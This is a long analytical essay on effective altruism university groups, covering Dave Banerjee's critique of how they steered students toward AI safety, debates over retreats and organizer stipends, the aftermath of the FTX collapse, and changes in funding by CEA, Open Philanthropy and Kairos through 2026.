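Dave Banerjee published *University EA Groups Need Fixing* on 3 August 2023, just after resigning as president of Columbia's EA group. As a first-year, he had heard that the group was a cult, was intrigued, and loved the Arete Fellowship. Three months after joining, he went to San Francisco for an EA conference and a retreat for longtermist organizers. He felt lost at the retreat because people kept bringing up strange ideas he knew nothing about, but he nodded and said that they made sense. He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. Other members rewarded him for saying so. Several months later, after rereading Hawking's post and others, he decided that he had been duped. He then found that members expected him to justify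 his doubts, though they had never asked him to justify the belief.

Banerjee thought the fellowship's syllabus had some of the same effect. In his admittedly exaggerated version, the first three weeks cover doing good, effective charities and animals, and the next three cover human extinction, longtermism and AI. The seventh week is about what the students themselves think, and the eighth is about taking action. Students won over by the middle weeks stay and run the next fellowship, while those who preferred the early weeks conclude that EA has no place for them.

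His best evidence came from a fellowship he had led. In the last week, he asked his students what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. He urged the two AI safety students to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. So without anyone having to change their mind, support for AI safety went from 40% of the class to 100% of the people he encouraged to go further.

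Banerjee suspected that he was overrating the discussion leaders' influence, and that people became highly engaged mainly because they already saw the world much as EA did. That weakens his complaint about persuasion but not his complaint about selection, which applies even if students' views never change. The highly engaged members he knew only partly fit this explanation. Those who had arrived committed to animal welfare, or with a strong background in biology, mostly stuck with animals or biosecurity. Everyone else had converged on AI safety, whether or not they knew anything about AI.

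### If the case for AI safety is sound

Banerjee accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem. In that case, careful students would tend to reach the same conclusion, and their agreement would not show that anything had gone wrong. But how much their agreement counts as evidence depends on whether they would also have accepted an unsound argument. If a fellowship and a retreat can win over 40% of students to a sound argument but only 10% to an unsound one, the number of converts is decent evidence that the argument is sound. If they can win over 40% to either, it is no evidence. Banerjee's account of the retreat suggests that his own experience was closer to the second case.

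If the conclusion is sound, students who reach it this way are right by luck, but their careers can still do a lot of good, and the worst outcome, a generation of talented people working on the wrong problem, is avoided. But AI safety researchers still have to choose between rival approaches, and someone who accepted the case at a retreat without questioning it is badly prepared to do that. Hawking thought the best researchers all had unusually good judgment, so a group that sacrificed judgment for numbers could lose its most valuable recruits. Students who cared about global health would still drift away, and so would the people most likely to notice any flaw in the case for AI safety.

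However, Banerjee's test for bad reasoning was too strict. He thought something had probably gone wrong whenever a student with no background in AI finished the fellowship believing that AI safety came first. But few people who worry about climate change have studied the atmosphere. He made an exception for mainstream causes, where a student can start with high confidence, and he accepted that everyone has to rely on other people's judgment on many of these questions. But under that exception, the students' belief would become less suspect as more of the public came to worry about AI, even if the students reasoned no better than before. His better suggestion was to ask newcomers why they took AI safety seriously, and to have them write out their reasoning about which problem to work on.

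### Retreats

Banerjee gave two reasons why retreats make people less able to resist bad ideas. The first is that guests find it uncomfortable to contradict the organizers in an unfamiliar place, among people who seem to know each other, so they hide their disagreements to fit in. The second is that they spend several days hearing confident claims about subjects they know little about, without taking time alone to read counterarguments. They end up trusting the other guests, and if they check the claims later, they are already half convinced.

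One of his own examples suggests otherwise. He ran a retreat for new members from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Penn, and by his account convinced none of them to take EA seriously. (He felt he had failed, which supports Hawking's point about what organizers think their job is.) A retreat evidently doesn't convert people by itself. The one that converted him came straight after a conference where he had about thirty one-to-one meetings, and nearly everyone there already agreed.

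Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, replied that retreats were risky but valuable because they gave students time to think about big questions and let them meet people who had changed their lives in response. McCurdy had often felt out of place at such events but did not regret going, and appreciated having another community to return to, where people could push back on the ideas. That partly answers Banerjee's second reason, since friends at home can offer the counterarguments that a retreat leaves no time for. It would help less at Columbia, where the friends at home were being rewarded for the same beliefs.

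Another commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clearer thinking and deliberately used an intense atmosphere to open people's minds. Many of its staff were convinced that human extinction was a serious risk, but this commenter never heard them apply the techniques to AI safety. The staff taught methods and let guests draw their own conclusions. The commenter became much less keen on continuing the university programmes in their current form after learning that EA retreats were using the same atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

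### Screening and paying organizers

McCurdy said that CEA shared the worry about groupthink and tried to screen for it. Interviewers challenged would-be organizers with counterarguments, and one of the most common reasons for rejecting a group was that its organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments. CEA still made mistakes, and sometimes let people through because students are supposed to be learning. This screening might catch a Bob who wants to run a group, but it can't do much about an Alice who left after the first session.

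Banerjee also thought that organizers' pay was outrageous, including his own. Other students run their clubs for nothing, and he expected the campus newspaper to attack the group if it found out about the pay. The money had not made him take the job more seriously, and he doubted that it led organizers to work many extra hours, since most came from wealthy families. He wanted Open Philanthropy to pay only those who needed the money. Otherwise, he thought it should cut the rate to something like $15 an hour if its exit survey showed that the pay had helped somewhat, and stop paying if it had done little. That rate would have been roughly 30–45% below the hourly rates in Open Philanthropy's later terms.

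McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs at college, and being paid to organize had freed up time for the group. CEA's stipends, which were separate from Open Philanthropy's, now went only to organizers who asked for them, because need was hard to check. CEA also held back part of the money until the end of the semester and was considering dropping stipends altogether. The opt-in system trusted students to judge their own need. McCurdy had opted out in the last semester of college, but the system relied on wealthier organizers doing the same.

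### A movement of its own

MacAskill told Banerjee that he too had felt pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would think differently if he had ended up among different people. He noted that new AI safety researchers are much easier for a group to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. His main proposal was that AI safety should have its own movement. Otherwise, he expected AI safety to end up "eating EA", which would then no longer be a place to ask how to do the most good.

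Some organizers had already reached a similar view on practical grounds. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had left Stanford's group to help set up AI safety groups in Boston, argued that AI safety groups generally achieved more than EA groups. He said they attracted more people with relevant skills, including graduate students and professors, many of whom did not need EA's moral philosophy to see why the work mattered. In *Why EA community building* (2023), Rob Gledhill of CEA agreed that the most straightforward way to get people to work on AI safety was to talk about AI safety, but he thought building EA groups was still the right choice for a significant number of organizers.

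One of MacAskill's readers feared that a split would worsen groupthink, because people who disagreed about causes still met at the same conferences. Another expected many AI safety people to keep coming to EA events after a split. A third objected to pushing out members who had come to AI safety through EA's principles. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar concern about the research field, which built its own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

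Separate clubs would solve one of Banerjee's problems. A student who joins an AI safety group that advertises itself honestly knows what its members believe, and nobody has to pretend the question is open. But the student may never spend a week on charities or animals, or meet someone who thinks malaria matters more than AI safety.

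## What groups and funders changed after the FTX collapse

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. By early 2024, some organizers were seeing less interest in EA and more in AI safety. The possible causes are hard to separate. FTX's collapse could have hurt EA groups by embarrassing them or cutting off their funding, and ChatGPT gave students a reason to care about AI whatever they thought of EA.

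### What FTX did to the groups

The first surveys, gathered in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023), suggested that students had hardly noticed the collapse. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Most had never come across EA, and of the 233 who had, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. CEA surveyed student organizers in May 2023 and found that they had few worries about their groups' image on campus and hardly any about FTX.

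But the collapse couldn't lower students' opinion of EA if they had never heard of it, and CEA's survey reached people who were still organizing. Existing members took the news harder. In a December 2022 survey by Rethink and CEA, satisfaction with the movement was down by half a point to a point on a ten-point scale, 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with EA. Student groups rely on a few committed members to run the stall and lead the fellowship, so losing those members' trust could have hurt the groups even if no first-year knew who Bankman-Fried was. However, the survey covered the whole movement, and respondents who said they were less likely to associate with EA did not necessarily quit.

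AnonymousEAForumAccount also compiled figures on what people did. The EA newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. New pledges to give away a share of one's income were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022, and CEA's online courses shrank. 80,000 Hours' figures held up much better. Some of the decline is probably because MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought unusual publicity in 2022. That can't explain the newsletter's losses, because it had grown almost every month since mid-2020. None of these figures include student groups, and AnonymousEAForumAccount deliberately left the causes for later.

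The evidence about the groups themselves comes mostly from organizers' reports from early 2024. One first-time organizer's group talked to about 200 people at a club fair and met one hostile visitor, who said EA let rich people feel good while they did bad things behind the scenes. Another club later pulled out of a joint event because its members had concerns about EA. The organizer suspected FTX had played a part, but as far as the organizer knew, neither the visitor nor the club had mentioned it.

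The best numbers come from the Netherlands, where about 291 students completed a university group's introductory fellowship in 2022 and about 212 did in 2023, a fall of 27%. The pandemic is an unlikely cause, since campus life was closer to normal in 2023. It may explain poor turnout in Sydney, where students had been slow to return to campus. But the Dutch count left out AI safety courses, which organizers said were attracting a lot of interest. Some students may have taken those courses instead, either because FTX had put them off EA or because ChatGPT had made AI more interesting.

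There is firmer evidence that groups were short of money. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon, September 2023) says that a drop in funding had made CEA raise its bar, so it was turning away some organizers it would have liked to support. It does not mention FTX, though many people had expected FTX to become one of the movement's biggest funders. From August 2022 to June 2023, CEA's grants for university groups' expenses came to $329,809 for 91 groups, or about $3,600 each. Open Philanthropy was also funding groups by then, but CEA's grants were far smaller than the $3 million for a single campus that its staff had talked of in late 2021.

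### AI safety clubs on twenty campuses

In July 2023, The Washington Post reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid many of their leaders. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint, 100 students had completed the discussion courses run by Gabriel Mukobi's group at Stanford. Mukobi tried to build on the interest that followed ChatGPT's release, and emailed students again after deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

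Mukobi's emails warned openly of human extinction, so students could see what worried the group. His recruitment plan was more guarded. Besides the "funnel", it included a decision to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation. If "unaligned" meant professors who did not share the group's concerns, he was avoiding some of the people best able to find flaws in its arguments. He told the Post that he understood why some people found the movement cultish.

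Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who taught a first-year class on human extinction, complained of an "alternate universe" that cut out academics. He liked how readable the movement's online writing was and noted that writers revised it in response to comments, much as they would after peer review, but the commenters were not necessarily experts. Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's funders, had given Edwards and his co-teacher, the epidemiologist Steve Luby, more than $1.5 million to start a Stanford research initiative, which also sponsored a student group. Luby found the case for worrying about AI persuasive. Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat, but the rapid release of new models had convinced him that AI safety deserved some attention.

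Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, thought the movement had hijacked the conversation about AI and was drawing attention away from present harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and models trained on artists' work without payment. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that algorithmic racism needed a robust response too, but that both present harms and more speculative risks came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. That may be true of a biased mortgage algorithm, but a company that trains a model on unpaid artists' work does so on purpose. Levine's better argument was that few other funders had been working on the more speculative risks.

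Academics have since become more interested in AI safety, but some still find the field closed off. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. In a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that the subject was so popular because students need advisors, funders need grant recipients and there is "free pizza".

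In 2023, Stanford was already planning an alignment course taught by a postdoctoral fellow instead of by students. Such a course lets students learn the subject from someone who doesn't need to recruit them.

### Undergraduates lose their pay

CEA was already rethinking stipends in September 2023, a month after Banerjee called them outrageous. Pijpers and colleagues were considering paying only the organizers who needed the money, but had not worked out whether this was practical. CEA had made the stipends opt-in, but 36 of the 43 people in its programme for new groups were getting one that autumn, so having to ask does not seem to have deterred many people.

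On 10 December 2024, Rose's *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* announced that EA groups would have to apply to CEA for funding from the new year, while Open Philanthropy would keep funding AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy would also stop offering new stipends to undergraduates, whatever their group's focus. On 21 January 2025, Rose added that graduate students running non-EA groups could still be paid. Universities pay graduate students for their time more often than they pay undergraduates, and Rose thought graduate students' time was worth more on average.

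Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an okay home for the EA groups but would never be an excellent one. Its staff had many other things to fund and little contact with organizers, while CEA was already mentoring organizers and running their retreats. Zabel had worried about this lack of support when the fellowship began. Rose also said Open Philanthropy thought as highly of student groups as before.

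Ending the stipends was a harder decision. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organizers said that pay had made them more motivated and effective and let them put in more hours. Some could not have organized without it. But many also reported mild or moderate disapproval from other students, or said they avoided mentioning the money for fear of what people would think. Student groups in other fields rarely paid undergraduates. Rose wanted organizers to save their "weirdness points", the limited oddness other people will tolerate, for EA's ideas. Rose cited Rosenfeld, by this time working at Open Philanthropy, whose 2022 post described how often he had to defend EA's spending.

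Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that making less effective grants to look frugal wastes money. Organizers could previously defend a stipend as cost-effective. Now they would have the awkward task of telling newcomers who came to learn about cost-effectiveness that the stipend was still cost-effective, but that funders had dropped it because newcomers wouldn't understand.

Zach Stein-Perlman answered that this begged the question, since Open Philanthropy evidently believed that dropping the stipends did more good overall, counting the effect on the groups' reputation. Another commenter, David T, added that paying organizers can make them work harder without the extra work being worth the money. A group that wants to make people more altruistic also has a particular reason to care if paying its organizers puts people off. That seems right, but Open Philanthropy published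 no figures for either the extra work or the disapproval, so outsiders can't check whether it weighed them correctly.

Several readers wanted a narrower change. One suggestion was to keep stipends for students with financial need, pay them ordinary campus wages, and accept financial aid or a previous campus job as evidence of need. This would have addressed Banerjee's complaint about paying wealthy organizers, without excluding poorer ones. An organizer running a group alone told CEA that an Open Philanthropy grant had been a "game changer", because they could not have studied, organized and held a job at the same time. Another commenter guessed that few organizers were in that position. A third commenter replied by citing a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week. Many organizers had been spending about that much time on their groups.

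The Centre for Effective Altruism did not start paying part-time organizers when it took over, though it was still considering whether to do so later. It was also paying two full-time organizers. In summer 2025 it paused its grants to groups for two months. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants are back*, payments resumed on 11 August 2025 for basic expenses, most commonly snacks, books and room bookings. Groups could still hold retreats, at $150 a person. (The website briefly said $15, which one reader called "a masterclass in tight budgeting".)

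### Another try at the elite campuses

CEA was still giving elite universities special attention in October 2024. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris, McCurdy and Dial, 2024) described extra mentoring and planning for groups at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. By June 2027, each group was supposed to be producing at least eight new highly engaged people a year, the same target CEA had set in 2021. This time the groups were to be "principles-first", meaning they would teach students how to compare causes without committing to any one of them.

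CEA told organizers not to pursue the target naively and also asked for "good epistemics". This only partly answered Hawking's 2022 complaint about such targets. In a footnote, CEA acknowledged that some organizers had been "overly zealous" in the past and said the groups were now "pretty far from that world".

That was probably true, because some of these groups had nearly stopped functioning. Joris P, who ran CEA's university team, reported that applications to the pilot groups' introductory fellowships averaged 32 per group in autumn 2024, up from 14 in autumn 2023, when two of the groups received none. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) lists Stanford's EA group among those CEA revived in 2025, although CEA had described it as one of the best in 2020. CEA did not say why these groups had declined. The FTX collapse may have contributed, as may organizers graduating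 or leaving to start AI safety groups.

The pilot groups continued to grow in 2025. Students finishing an introductory fellowship rose from 113 to 235, and highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84. (CEA's post lists these increases as 209% and 233%, but they are 108% and 133%.) Fellowship graduates at the other groups CEA supported rose only from about 650 to 700, so the extra attention may well have helped the pilot groups. But the pilot groups started from a low point, and there is no way to tell how much of their growth was recovery without figures from before FTX's collapse. If there were still ten pilot groups, they averaged about eight highly engaged members each, while the target was eight new ones per group every year.

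### Kairos and the AI safety groups

Open Philanthropy funded the AI safety groups itself until July 2025, when it handed their funding to Kairos, a small nonprofit that was already mentoring organizers. Kairos' new Pathfinder Fellowship combined the money and the mentoring, which addressed Zabel's earlier worry for these groups too. Kairos gave each group $500 at first, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organizers drew up with their mentors. Groups could expect about as much money as before, but those without their own legal entity now got a card with a spending limit instead of money in an organizer's bank account. The card made spending easier to track, which had been difficult when Open Philanthropy sent lump sums to students.

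Undergraduates still get no pay under Pathfinder's terms for autumn 2026. According to Ogar's *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (2026) and the Pathfinder website, organizers can apply for money for expenses such as computing time, speakers and pizza, but only graduate students can apply for a stipend. Applicants must know enough about AI safety to explain the main risks to a beginner. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, they spend about an hour on written questions and a short recording, and Kairos makes most decisions without a call. This gives Kairos less opportunity to conduct the kind of challenging interview CEA described in 2023.

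In autumn 2025, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. In 2026, Kairos said that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years. The student groups will get only part of this money, because it also has to cover a large research-training programme, workshops and an incubator for new organizations. Kairos plans to start more groups at top universities, fund regional organizers and arrange for organizers to spend time with other groups.

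Kairos had identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after going through one of its programmes, and believed that it deserved much of the credit in a large share of these cases. It did not compare them with similar students who had not taken part. Georgia Tech's AI safety group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, a year that Khire, yix and colleagues called an outlier in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. Even so, the result casts doubt on Stiffman's 2022 estimate that fewer than 1% of a club's members would find work in the field, since a club would need 1,500 members for 15 people to be 1% of them.

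Kairos also thinks that its most promising participants now start making a difference within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it estimated earlier. It attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to quit university or well-paid jobs. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI is close, but Banerjee took several months to decide that he had been talked into his belief in AI safety, and a student who has dropped out by then will find it harder to change course. One reader of the announcement worried instead that people trained in AI safety might end up helping AI companies move faster. Someone who ran an AI safety group replied that Kairos screened for people who cared about the risks and taught them to ask whether their work was helping.

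### The money comes back

In December 2025, jenn's Forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* returned to the arguments of 2022. Many Anthropic employees knew about EA and planned to donate, and people expected the company to go public, which would let employees sell some of their shares. jenn thought FTX's collapse had cut short the discussion of how a lot of money affects a community that relies on trust. jenn welcomed more money for good charities but wondered who would join the community because of it and who would leave.

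One reader worried less about a student "scamming a free trip" than about organizations that might avoid criticizing AI companies for fear of upsetting donors who still owned shares in them. This reader suggested that organizations disclose how much of their money came from such donors and cap that proportion. Another expected Anthropic's newly rich employees to choose their own charities, as most big donors do, so that little of their money would pass through the movement.

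Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and sold about $81 billion of shares (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The sale alone does not show how much Anthropic's employees will donate, or whether any of their donations will reach student groups.

By then, the argument over recruitment had also returned. The Centre for Effective Altruism had built its strategy for 2025 and 2026 around growth, calling it "Community Building 101". Harri Besceli, who ran CEA's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021, objected in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (2026). Besceli had mainly judged groups by whether their members got jobs that looked impactful, and now thought this was a mistake. An organizer whose funding depends on which jobs members take can't easily give them neutral career advice. Besceli compared such an organizer to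 a university careers adviser who keeps the job only if students enter particular careers.

Besceli, who had applied the targets, made the same complaint about them as Hawking, but could not say how much the incentive had changed organizers' behaviour. Like MacAskill, Besceli thought that anyone who mainly wanted more people working on AI safety should recruit for AI safety openly.

McCurdy, who led CEA's work on growth, replied that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". McCurdy agreed that every measure can distort behaviour, but wanted some way to see whether people were acting on EA's ideas. McCurdy also asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. Another commenter compared organizers to science teachers, who can explain what their field has found and still encourage students to question it. Others doubted that EA's conclusions were as well established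 as those of cell biology. Another commenter feared that EA would become a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and saw this as one more reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get.

Besceli argued that EA was "dying" as an open question, based largely on personal impressions and a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called it an ideology. One reader pointed to the 2024 survey of the movement, which found that overall satisfaction was stable but lower among people who had been involved for longer. Their lower satisfaction fits Besceli's impression that EA no longer serves its experienced members well. The survey can't show whether CEA's growth strategy made things worse, because the strategy had barely begun.
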